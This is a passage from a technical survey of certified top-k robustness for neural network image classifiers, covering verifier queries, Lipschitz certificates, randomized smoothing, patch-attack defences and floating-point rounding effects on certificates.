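| Relaxed top-2, where k may vary with the input | (b ≥ a or c ≥ a or d ≥ a) and (c ≥ a or d ≥ a or c ≥ b or d ≥ b) |

If relaxed top-K robustness requires the same k across the whole ball, a single input may not refute it. The simplest solution is to run a separate fixed-set query for each k up to K and accept if at least one query has no counterexample.

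*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual competition for verifiers uses formulas in which "or" joins groups of comparisons and "and" joins the comparisons within each group. The first four rows already have this form, but the membership formula grows quickly because it has one group for every choice of k rivals, or about 8 trillion groups for 1,000 labels and k = 5. The test on enclosures avoids this growth by counting.

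The last row has the opposite form. Multiplying it out gives 3 × 4 = 12 groups, before removing duplicates. For ten labels and K = 5, the original formula has 95 comparisons but multiplies out to 9 × 16 × 21 × 24 × 25 = 1,814,400 groups.

Afzal and colleagues give a general method for such formulas. Their grammar allows any combination, using "and" and "or", of linear comparisons of logits and statements about confidence, which is a label's softmax score as a percentage. They replace each confidence statement with linear comparisons that imply it. For example, a label's confidence is below 80% whenever some rival's logit is less than ln 4 ≈ 1.386 below its own. With confidence statements, a user can write a claim that ignores a change of label unless the network is confident in the new one. If the threshold is 80%, a tie for first place never violates such a claim, because two tied labels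 can have at most 50% each.

Most verifiers work best with comparisons joined only by "and" or only by "or". Afzal and colleagues therefore add layers to the network that evaluate the formula, so that the verifier only has to compare one output with a threshold. For the fixed top-2 set, that output can be

ReLU(c − a) + ReLU(d − a) + ReLU(c − b) + ReLU(d − b),

which is zero exactly when neither C nor D scores higher than A or B. With the enclosures above, only c − b can be positive, and it is at most 0.5. The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, and these bounds don't settle the claim.

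For a formula that mixes "and" with "or", they use a small positive number η. Applied to the last row of the table, their construction gives

- G₁ = ReLU(η − (a − b)) + ReLU(η − (a − c)) + ReLU(η − (a − d))
- G₂ = ReLU(η − (a − c)) + ReLU(η − (a − d)) + ReLU(η − (b − c)) + ReLU(η − (b − d))
- output = ReLU(1.5η − G₁) + ReLU(1.5η − G₂)

At a counterexample, each group contains a difference that is zero or negative, so G₁ and G₂ are both at least η and the output is at most η. Therefore, if the verifier proves that the output is above η throughout the ball, the ball contains no counterexample. The converse can fail when the leads are smaller than η, so the verifier may report a false counterexample. With η = 0.0001, Afzal and colleagues saw no such errors in their experiments. The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

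### Experiments with top-2 queries

Afzal and colleagues tested their method on networks and images from earlier competitions, using α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The top-2 experiments used 90 queries about MNIST digits and 305 about CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They let k vary with the input for relaxed top-2 robustness and for affinity robustness, which adds permitted groups of labels.

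| Claim | MNIST: proved | MNIST: refuted | MNIST: timed out | CIFAR-10: proved | CIFAR-10: refuted | CIFAR-10: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique winner | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 72.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| Fixed top-2 set | 68.1% | 23.4% | 8.5% | 45.2% | 13.5% | 41.3% |
| Relaxed top-2 | 82.2% | 10.0% | 7.8% | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| Top-2 affinity | 78.9% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 53.1% | 9.5% | 37.4% |

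On MNIST, relaxing the claim halved the share of refuted queries. Requiring the top-2 set to stay the same raised that share slightly, which can happen because this claim is not weaker than the original.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 220 unique-winner claims but only 157 relaxed top-2 robustness claims, although a unique winner implies relaxed top-2 robustness. At least 63 of the 120 relaxed queries that timed out were therefore about true claims. The verifier also proved affinity robustness more often than relaxed robustness, although affinity robustness is the stronger property. These proof rates therefore show how hard the queries were for this verifier, not how many of the claims are true.

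Afzal and colleagues suggest that mixing "and" and "or" makes the search harder. That may not be the whole reason, because their confidence claims use a similar mixture, yet timeouts became rarer as they raised the confidence threshold. But a higher threshold also makes those claims easier to satisfy.

For K = 2, the mixture is unnecessary. Suppose an input satisfies the last formula in the table of counterexamples. If c ≥ a or d ≥ a, both halves are true. Otherwise the first half requires b ≥ a, and the second requires c ≥ b or d ≥ b. But then c ≥ a or d ≥ a after all. So the whole formula is equivalent to

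c ≥ a or d ≥ a.

When k may vary with the input, relaxed top-2 robustness therefore means only that the top label always beats every label outside the original top two. For ten labels, the query joins eight comparisons with "or", one fewer than the unique-winner query. The enclosures in the running example prove this property because A's lower bound of 5 exceeds the upper bounds of the labels outside the top two, 4.5 and 1. The shortcut doesn't extend to K = 3, because changing the order from A-B-C-D to C-A-D-B changes every top-k set up to k = 3 even though A still beats D.

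Afzal and colleagues left out a set of traffic-sign networks because, on every image, the top label had 100% confidence and the other labels had 0%. The logits could still rank the other labels, even if their confidences round to 0%.

### Bounds or exact solving

An exact solver for ReLU networks works even when the enclosures are wide. For each combination of on and off neurons, the logits are linear, so each group of comparisons joined by "and" becomes a system of linear inequalities. For an ℓ∞ ball, linear programming can determine whether the system has a solution. In the running example, the fixed top-2 claim requires four such systems for each combination, and the candidate set requires two. With rational weights and exact arithmetic, all the claims in the table of counterexamples are therefore decidable, as is a unique-winner claim. But a top-k claim doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

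Bounds take much less computation and also work for smooth activation functions, but how much they prove depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds can be very loose for ordinary networks but that suitable training can make them tight.

The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how many more claims a tool can prove by splitting the problem. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes linear bounds without splitting, proved 544 claims in the main track, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 1,982. The comparison is inexact because α,β-CROWN also ran on a graphics processor and took part in 24 benchmarks, against 17 for SuperSimple. In a separate run on 60,000 unique-winner queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994. For one network, it ran out of time on 14% of the queries.

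The two approaches work well together because the bounds can settle most of a query's comparisons before the exact solver starts. In the running example, the fixed top-2 claim needs four comparisons. The enclosures prove three of them (A beats C, A beats D, and B beats D), so the solver only has to look for an input where c ≥ b. In the first of the two small networks, it would prove that no such input exists, and in the second it would find one at t = −1.

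## How have top-k guarantees been obtained, and how much did they gain?

Top-k guarantees have mostly come from two approaches. One trains a network so that certifying an answer takes little more computation than producing it. The other replaces the network's answer with a vote over many altered copies of the input. Fewer guarantees have come from verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which try to prove a claim about an already trained network and sometimes spend many minutes on one image.

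### A certificate from one pass through the network

Leino and Fredrikson start with a Lipschitz constant Lⱼᵢ for each pair of labels j and i. Within a distance ε, the difference between the two logits changes by at most εLⱼᵢ. For each label j among the k highest at x, they compute the margin

mⱼᵏ(x) = (logit of j) − (largest value of [logit of i] + εLⱼᵢ over all labels i outside the top k).

If this margin is positive, no outsider can catch label j anywhere in the ball. They then take a minimum and a maximum:

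- mᵏ(x) is the smallest margin among the k insiders. If it is positive, the top-k set is fixed.
- m(x) is the largest mᵏ(x) for k from 1 to K. If it is positive, at least one top-k set is fixed, so relaxed top-K robustness holds.

Suppose four labels A, B, C and D have logits 5, 4.6, 3 and 1, and εLⱼᵢ = 1 for every pair:

| k | Lowest insider's logit | Highest outsider's logit, plus 1 | mᵏ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
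| 1 | 5 | 5.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For K = 1, m(x) is −0.6 and the certificate fails. For K = 2 it is 0.6, which certifies the set {A, B}.

A smaller constant for one pair can change the result. If εLⱼᵢ were only 0.25 for A and B, A's margin over B would be 5 − 4.85 = 0.15, which is enough to certify A as the unique winner.

Leino and Fredrikson then add an output ⊥, meaning "reject", to the network. Its logit is the highest ordinary logit minus m(x). In the example, ⊥ has a logit of 5 + 0.6 = 5.6 for K = 1, which is higher than A's logit of 5, so the network rejects the input. For K = 2, ⊥ has a logit of 5 − 0.6 = 4.4, so A has the highest logit and the network does not reject the input.

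Their Theorem 1 states that relaxed top-K robustness holds at x if ⊥ does not have the highest logit. This follows because m(x) is then positive, so mᵏ(x) is positive for some k ≤ K. For that k, every label in the top-k set at x keeps a higher logit than every label outside it throughout the ball, so the set stays the same, provided that it contains exactly k labels at x.

If m(x) is exactly zero, ⊥ ties with the winner and the theorem gives no guarantee. A program that can only approximate m(x) should therefore reject the input unless it has proved that m(x) is positive. Here ⊥ is an answer that the program prints, whereas Crook and colleagues use ⊥ for a program that never halts.

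The relaxed network rejects fewer inputs because its certified regions can touch. Two inputs certified for different unique winners must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would lie in both balls and have two different unique winners. A strip at least 2ε wide therefore separates the certified regions of any two classes, and the network must reject every input in it. A certificate for the pair {A, B} can fill the strip between A and B. For example, suppose the logits of A, B and C are −x, x and −3, with ε = 0.5. For K = 1, the network rejects every x from −0.5 to 0.5. For K = 2, it rejects nothing, because it certifies {A, B} for x between −2.5 and 2.5 and a single label outside that range.

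Leino and Fredrikson bound the Lipschitz constants by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the length of its input. They estimate it with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the stretch factor settles. These estimates approach the true norm from below, so stopping early could make the certificate unsound. Leino and Fredrikson run the method to convergence before testing, but for only two steps per batch during training.

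Leino and Fredrikson's certificate takes milliseconds to certify a whole batch of inputs for a property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. They report that DeepSafe took an average of 7.6 hours for each input it certified, and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of them. But DeepSafe analysed an existing network and searched for the largest safe radius, whereas Leino and Fredrikson trained a new network to be easy to certify at one fixed radius.

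### Standard and relaxed training compared

Because ⊥ is an output of the network, training can take certification into account. The usual losses decrease as the correct label's logit rises above all the others. The others include the logit for ⊥, so training also has to increase m(x).

Leino and Fredrikson trained standard networks, which correspond to K = 1, and relaxed networks with K = 3 or K = 5 on EuroSAT (satellite images of ten types of land), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The ℓ2 radius was 0.141. If colour values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of this length evenly over a 64 × 64 colour image changes each value by about 0.0013, or a third of a step on a 256-level brightness scale.

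| Images | Training | Verified-robust accuracy | Rejected | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | standard | 0.749 | 0.204 | 0.862 |
| EuroSAT | relaxed, K = 3 | 0.908 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 0.281 | 0.640 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed, K = 5 | 0.360 | 0.562 | 0.706 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | standard | 0.224 | 0.639 | 0.346 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | relaxed, K = 5 | 0.277 | 0.447 | 0.537 |

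The figures are averages over ten training runs that differed very little, except for the standard Tiny-ImageNet row, which comes from an earlier paper.

Verified-robust accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points on EuroSAT, 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. But the two rows for each dataset measure different claims. An image counts as correct for a standard network when the correct label is certified as the unique winner, and for a relaxed network when the correct label is in a certified set of up to K labels. If several sets are certified, the scoring uses the largest, so an image can count as correct even when the relaxed network has also certified a wrong label as the unique winner. On EuroSAT, a random set of three labels would contain the correct one 30% of the time.

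The last column shows how much the easier scoring contributes, because ordinary accuracy also rises when any of K labels may be correct. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 23.3 points, far more than verified-robust accuracy did. The standard network certified 59% of the images it labelled correctly, while the relaxed network certified 51% of the images with the correct label in its top five. Between the standard and relaxed networks, the corresponding share fell from 65% to 52% on Tiny-ImageNet and rose from 87% to 92% on EuroSAT.

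Rejecting fewer images also doesn't guarantee more useful answers. The relaxed Tiny-ImageNet network certified a set for 55.3% of images, but the set contained the correct label for only 27.7% of all images. So about half of its certified sets were wrong, compared with 38% of the standard network's certified labels.

The published results don't include a standard network scored by the relaxed rule, so the effect of the training can't be separated from that of the weaker claim. Some evidence suggests that the training itself helped. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a top-1 certificate to 5% of the images that the standard network rejected, or about 3% of all test images. Leino and Fredrikson suggest that the relaxed objective made these top-1 guarantees easier to learn, but they don't report how many images lost a top-1 certificate, so the net effect on top-1 certification is unknown.

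The gain was larger where the labels overlap. The standard EuroSAT network rejected 39% of the highway images, many of which also show fields or houses, and the relaxed network certified 72% of these. Networks that could only combine labels from groups chosen in advance gained less overall.

### A vote over noisy copies

The method of Jia and colleagues works with any classifier because it uses only the labels the classifier outputs. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and scores each label by the probability that the classifier assigns it to the noisy input. The resulting smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the highest scores.

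These scores can't change quickly, because moving the input a short distance barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If a label has probability p at x, then moving x by an ℓ2 distance R can lower that probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ). It falls this far when the label occupies everything on one side of a plane and the input moves directly away from that side. The total probability of a group of labels can rise from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ).

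If k rivals push a label out of the top k at some input, any t of them must have a total probability at least t times as large as the label's. Jia and colleagues turn this into an equation for the certified radius R:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = the smallest value, for t from 1 to k, of Φ(Φ⁻¹(qₜ) + R/σ)/t.

Here p is a lower bound on the label's probability, and qₜ is the sum of the t lowest upper bounds among the k rivals with the highest upper bounds. At any distance below R, the left side is larger than the right, so k rivals can't all reach the label's probability.

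For k = 1 the equation reduces to

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q₁)),

which is the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had found for a single winner in 2019. If all we know about the rivals is that their total is at most 1 − p, this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is positive only if p is above one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the version with both probabilities can certify a positive radius even when p is below one half.

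Consider a label with probability 0.45, two rivals with a total of 0.55, and σ = 0.5. The table treats the probabilities as known exactly:

| Rivals' probabilities | Top-1 radius | Top-2 radius from t = 1 | Top-2 radius from t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.15 | 0.032 | 0.228 | 0.153 |
| 0.275 and 0.275 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.153 |

Each value of t gives a valid radius, so we can use the larger one. In the first row, the label nearly ties with its strongest rival, so its top-1 radius is tiny. Its top-2 radius is seven times as large, because the rival at 0.15 would also have to overtake it. In the second row, comparing the label with each rival separately gains nothing, and the gain comes from t = 2, because no noisy copy can count for both rivals.

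If we again know only that the rivals' total is at most 1 − p, the equation has a simple solution:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(k/(k + 1))).

The radius is positive exactly when p is above 1/(k + 1), so the classifier must predict a label on more than half of the noisy copies for a top-1 certificate, but on just over a sixth for a top-5 certificate. A radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5 requires about 84% of the copies for top-1, 63% for top-3 and 51% for top-5.

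Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a large network, so Jia and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. They turn the counts into bounds in two ways. The first method bounds only the label's probability and assigns the rest to the other labels. The second bounds each label's probability separately, with a stricter confidence level for each so that all the bounds hold at once. The second method works better at small radii and the first at large ones. They solve the equation by binary search, rounding the radius down.

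Jia and colleagues measured certified top-k accuracy, which is how often the true label is guaranteed to stay in the top k. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it was 46.6% for top-1, 57.8% for top-3 and 62.8% for top-5 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.2% for top-1, 58.8% for top-2 and 67.2% for top-3. Jia and colleagues used the same trained network for every k, so the whole increase comes from the claim getting weaker as k grows, unlike the gains from relaxed training.

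They also observed that the gains in accuracy from top-1 to top-3 to top-5 on ImageNet were about as large at every radius as without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller than without an attack, and they shrank as the radius grew.

Jia and colleagues prove that their radius is tight. For any perturbation larger than the radius, they can construct a classifier that fits the same probability bounds but drops the label from the top k. A particular network may well keep the label under much larger perturbations, but proving this would take more information than the probabilities at x.

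### What the sampled guarantee covers

Leino and Fredrikson's certificate is a proof about the network's own logits, barring arithmetic errors. The guarantee from noisy copies differs in two ways.

The top-k guarantee from randomized smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, which can rank labels differently from the original network. Suppose the network ranks A first on 60% of the noisy copies of an input and C first on the other 40%, with B always second. Only first places count, so B's score is zero and the smoothed top-2 set is {A, C}. But the network ranks B in its top two for every copy, while A or C may be last for some of them.

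Second, the guarantee holds only with high confidence. Jia and colleagues allow a 0.001 probability that sampling produces an invalid radius, so on average up to one in 1,000 certificates may be wrong. More noisy copies give larger radii at the same confidence, but no finite number gives certainty. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits the top-1 radius to about 3.81σ.

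Using the smoothed classifier also requires sampling to estimate which k labels have the highest probabilities. As printed, Jia and colleagues' prediction algorithm compares the first-ranked label with the second, the second with the third, and so on up to the k-th and (k + 1)-th, and abstains if any pair is too close to order with enough confidence. For k = 2, it abstains on counts of 45,000 for A, 44,900 for B and 10,100 for C, even though {A, B} is clearly the top-2 set. The order of A and B doesn't matter for the set, so an algorithm that tested only members against non-members could return {A, B}.

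Sampling takes far more computation than a Lipschitz certificate. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 108 seconds per image. It proposes training a second network to predict the label probabilities directly. A calibration step then turns the predictions into radii for the top label, again with a high-probability guarantee. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, lists the heavy computation of sampling and the lack of certainty as the two main drawbacks of smoothing. However, smoothing made ImageNet results possible when, according to Jia and colleagues, the other certified methods could not handle such large networks.

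### Changing a few pixels or one patch

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) limits the number of pixels an attacker can change, which describes an attacker who changes a few pixels completely better than an ℓ2 ball does. The method keeps a random selection of pixels (1,000 for an ImageNet image) and blanks out the rest, instead of adding noise. Each label's score is again the probability that the classifier predicts it.

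The attack can affect the answer only if the selection includes a changed pixel. For an image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels with five changed, the probability h of this is about 9.6%. The attacker can therefore lower a label's probability by at most h and raise the total for any group of rivals by at most h. A label stays in the top k if, for some t up to k,

p − h > (qₜ + h)/t.

If we know only p, this becomes p > 1/(k + 1) + h. With five changed pixels, the label needs about 60% of the selections for a top-1 certificate and 35% for a top-3 certificate.

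On 500 ImageNet test images with five pixels changed, certified accuracy was 60.8% for top-1 and 69.2% for top-3. As with Gaussian noise, the result concerns the true label and holds with high confidence for the smoothed classifier. Jia and colleagues call their bound almost tight because, for k above 1, no method that uses only the smoothed classifier's label probabilities could raise the guaranteed number of changed pixels by more than one.

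They also converted the earlier Gaussian certificates to pixel counts, which gave only 9.0% for top-3 and zero for top-1. Five pixels have 15 colour values, so changing each from 0 to 1 moves the image by √15 ≈ 3.87. At σ = 1, the largest noise level they tried, even a unanimous vote certifies a top-1 radius of only about 3.81. The same vote can certify a top-3 radius of up to about 4.5, so a few images pass. Choosing a method that suits the attack mattered much more here than weakening the claim from top-1 to top-3.

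Zhou and colleagues obtained top-k guarantees in 2025 without random sampling. Their defence against patch attacks, CostCert, uses the kind of vote in the earlier panda example. Each copy shows a narrow strip of the image, and the collection of copies is fixed, so the program can count every vote exactly. Votes from copies that the patch doesn't touch are safe, or "clean". If the true label has more clean votes than any rival, the smallest number of extra votes that could push it out of the top k is

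k × (its clean votes) − (total clean votes of its k strongest rivals).

CostCert certifies the image if, wherever the patch is placed, it touches fewer copies than the number of votes an attacker needs to push the true label out of the top k. For the panda, the attacker needs 2 × 6 − (4 + 4) = 4 votes but controls only 3.

Older methods compare the true label with one rival at a time. Zhou and colleagues tested both ways of counting on ImageNet with the same votes from the same network. For patches that cover 1% of the image, the results were:

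| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 70.3% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Certified, one rival at a time | 46.1% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Certified by CostCert | 46.1% | 63.2% | 69.6% |

Going from top-1 to top-5 raised certified accuracy by 12.4 points with separate comparisons and by 23.5 points with CostCert. CostCert's gain is larger than the 17.4-point rise in ordinary accuracy, so it can't come only from accepting more labels as correct. For patches that cover 3% of the image, CostCert's certified accuracy rose from 37.0% for top-1 to 64.0% for top-5, while separate comparisons reached 47.2% for top-5. PatchGuard, an older defence that also discards suspicious votes, did slightly better than CostCert for top-1 but worse for top-3 and top-5.

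Separate comparisons tend to give either a strong guarantee or none. For the median image, the smallest k they could certify was 1 with patches 32 pixels wide and 1,000, the full list of labels, with patches 48 pixels wide. If the true label has no more clean votes than the attacker controls, a separate comparison allows any rival to catch up, even one with no clean votes. All 999 rivals then count as threats, although the attacker doesn't have enough votes to raise them all.

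For wide patches, a top-k certificate may be possible even when a top-1 certificate is not. The strips in this experiment are 19 pixels wide, so if there is one for each of the image's 224 columns, a patch 96 pixels wide touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of them. The true label then has at most 110 clean votes, and the attacker can give a single rival 114, so no image can get a top-1 certificate. But raising two rivals to 110 votes each could take 220 votes, more than the attacker's 114, so a top-2 certificate is still possible. Against 96-pixel patches, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of the images, depending on the dataset and on whether k was 5 or 10, while PatchGuard certified none.

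### Where results stand in 2026

CostCert and the top-2 queries of Afzal and colleagues both date from 2025. Few newer top-k results appear to exist, and general accounts of certification still focus on a single label. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes the central problem as finding the largest perturbation that leaves the prediction unchanged. Brau and colleagues also state their main certificate for the top label.

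Networks have since become better suited to the Lipschitz approach. Leino and Fredrikson used small convolutional networks and estimated each layer's norm. Brau and colleagues describe a decade of work on layers designed to keep the Lipschitz constant at a known value, usually 1, and report that increasingly capable networks now use them. It is unclear how much relaxed training would gain on these networks, so the 2021 figures are evidence that the method worked, but not reliable estimates of what it would achieve now.

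For a network whose logit vector has a Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues certify the winner up to a radius equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by √2·L. The √2·L limit derived earlier applies to every pair of logits, so the same formula certifies a fixed top-k set if we replace the winner's lead with the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th logits. With L = 1 and the logits 5, 4.6, 3 and 1, one pass through the network certifies the top-1 set up to a radius of 0.28, the top-2 set up to 1.13 and the top-3 set up to 1.41.

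Top-k membership can have a larger radius than these pairwise comparisons give, for the same reason that CostCert improves on separate comparisons. Suppose L = 1 and the logits of A, B and C are 5, 1 and 1. Comparing A with each rival separately certifies it up to a radius of 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. But to push A out of the top two, a perturbation must bring the logits of both B and C at least level with A's. The smallest change in the logits that does this moves all three to 7/3, lowering A by 8/3 and raising B and C by 4/3 each. Its length is √(64/9 + 16/9 + 16/9) ≈ 3.27, so A stays in the top two under any shorter perturbation.

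## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the program that runs?

The tests in the previous sections treat logits as real numbers. A deployed network computes them in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of most operations. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, about seven decimal digits. A certificate that is correct in real-number arithmetic may therefore be wrong for the program that runs.

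### How much of a lead rounding can remove

Suppose A's logit is 0.09 in real arithmetic and B's is 0.08. The network computes A's logit by adding 0.09 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000. Float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the sum rounds to 1,000,000.0625 and the subtraction leaves 0.0625. If the network computes B's logit directly, it gets about 0.08, so the program returns B even though A's logit is larger in real arithmetic.

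To rule this out, we need a limit on the rounding error. Let η now be a number such that every computed logit is within η of its real value, at every input in the ball that the program can receive. If A and B have real logits a and b, then

(computed logit of A) − (computed logit of B) ≥ (a − η) − (b + η) = (a − b) − 2η.

The program ranks A above B whenever A's lead in real arithmetic exceeds 2η. In the example, rounding near one million can move A's logit by about 0.0313, so A would need a lead of more than 0.0626 but has only 0.01. A lead of exactly 2η isn't enough, because the two errors could produce a tie. If we know only that each error is at most η, no smaller threshold is safe.

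The argument compares two labels and doesn't depend on A being the winner, so it also applies when comparing a label inside a set with one outside it. Rounding cannot change a fixed top-k set if every label in the set leads every label outside it by more than 2η throughout the ball. For a candidate set, the highest-scoring label inside must lead the highest-scoring label outside by more than 2η. The simplest way to apply these conditions is to widen every enclosure by η at both ends and run the earlier tests unchanged.

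The enclosures in the earlier example were [5, 6] for A, [4, 5.5] for B, [2, 4.5] for C and [0, 1] for D. If η = 0.3, the top-3 set {A, B, C} is still certified, because C's lower bound exceeds D's upper bound by 1, which is more than 2η = 0.6. The candidate set {A, B} is no longer certified, because A's lower bound exceeds C's upper bound by only 0.5, and the program could compute 4.7 for A and 4.8 for C. A claim about a set still requires a gap larger than 2η, but the relevant gap may be wider than the one for a unique winner.

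With exact arithmetic, a verifier can prove any positive uniform lead by refining its bounds. Refinement doesn't reduce η, the bound on the deployed program's rounding error, so this test can never certify a lead of 2η or less in real arithmetic. Certifying a lead that small takes a closer analysis of the rounding errors or a more precise program.

The certifier is also a program, and its own rounding could make a lower bound too high or an upper bound too low. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, treats this problem separately from rounding errors in the deployed network. A certifier can keep its bounds valid by calculating with fractions, or by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but neither precaution affects the errors in the deployed network.

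### What the program does at a tie

Rounding can also turn a lead into an exact tie. If the network in the first example passed B's logit through one million as well, both logits would come out as 0.0625. The argmax routine must still return one label, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that all standard implementations return the first of the tied labels. The program therefore returns A if A comes before B in the list, and swapping their order would change the answer without changing either logit. A routine that returns exactly k labels must also break ties for k-th place.

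An index rule determines the answer at one input, but not at nearby inputs. In an example from Tobler and colleagues, the two logits are 0.9x and −0.9x. They tie at x = 0, where the program returns the first label, but the second label wins at every negative x, however close to zero.

An older certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson wrongly accepted this tie. Its "reject" logit ⊥ is the highest value that any rival could reach within the ball. To leave out the winner, the code excluded every label whose logit equalled the winner's, which also excluded the tied rival. With no rivals left, the reject logit became minus infinity instead of 1.8ε, so the code certified the input for every ε. Tobler and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs where all the logits are equal, and found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST.

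If A and B have equal logits throughout the ball, the program prints A everywhere, so "the argmax never changes" is true of the program. Tobler and colleagues define robustness this way, so their definition is weaker than a unique-winner claim. Their test is stricter than the definition because it requires a lead greater than ε times the Lipschitz constant. A tie therefore fails the test even at ε = 0, where the ball contains a single input and the definition is trivially satisfied.

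### The same network with its sums in another order

Floating-point addition can give different results when the order changes. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms of a sum in a different order on each run, so one network can give different outputs for the same input.

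*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program might produce. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound but not, in general, practically sound. If the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, the intervals also contain the program's result. But if the hardware may add in any order, some inputs produce results outside the intervals.

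For example, a verifier that adds the three numbers above in the second order makes no rounding error and returns the interval [1, 1]. This is correct for the real sum, but a program that adds them in the first order outputs 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic has the same problem, because it also returns 1.

An attacker can exploit the difference between real and computer arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment, for example by swapping the classes. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded these networks' outputs. The result shows that a certificate needs to state which arithmetic it covers. It doesn't show how often ordinary certificates fail, because these networks were designed to deceive.

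For the 2η condition, this means that η must cover every order the hardware might use. Murray uses a standard error bound that does. When a program computes a sum of n products, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a minute term for results too close to zero to store at full precision. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32 and 2⁻⁵³ for double precision. For small nu, the first factor is about nu. In the example with three numbers, the bound is about 3 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 6, which allows for both 0 and 1. It is large compared with the true answer because rounding errors grow with the numbers inside the calculation, even if these nearly cancel at the end.

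### Carrying a Lipschitz certificate over to floating point

A Lipschitz certificate usually overestimates how fast the logits can change, and this slack might absorb the rounding error. Murray tested this on three float32 networks with the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. The slack was not always enough. For each network, he collected 30 pairs of inputs in which the certifier certified the first but the program gave the second a different label. But the certified radii for these pairs were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no such pair.

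Murray then changed the MNIST network as in the first example, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this leaves the network almost unchanged, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But for 24 of the approved images, the search now found another image within the certified distance that the program labels differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss some.

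A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, so no limit on the rate of change holds for the program. Murray keeps the constant K for the real-number margin and bounds the rounding error separately. Let x be the centre of the ball and x′ any input in it that the format can represent. Let E(centre) and E(ball) be bounds on how far the computed margin can differ from the real one, at x and throughout the ball. Then

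- computed margin at x′ ≥ real margin at x′ − E(ball)
- real margin at x′ ≥ real margin at x − Kε
- real margin at x ≥ computed margin at x − E(centre)

Adding these gives the test. The label keeps its lead throughout the ball if, for every rival,

computed margin at x > Kε + E(centre) + E(ball).

If every logit is within η of its real value, each of the two error terms is at most 2η, so the computed lead at the centre must exceed Kε + 4η. The earlier condition needed only 2η because it started from a proven lead between real logits, whereas this certificate starts from computed logits and must also allow for rounding error at the centre.

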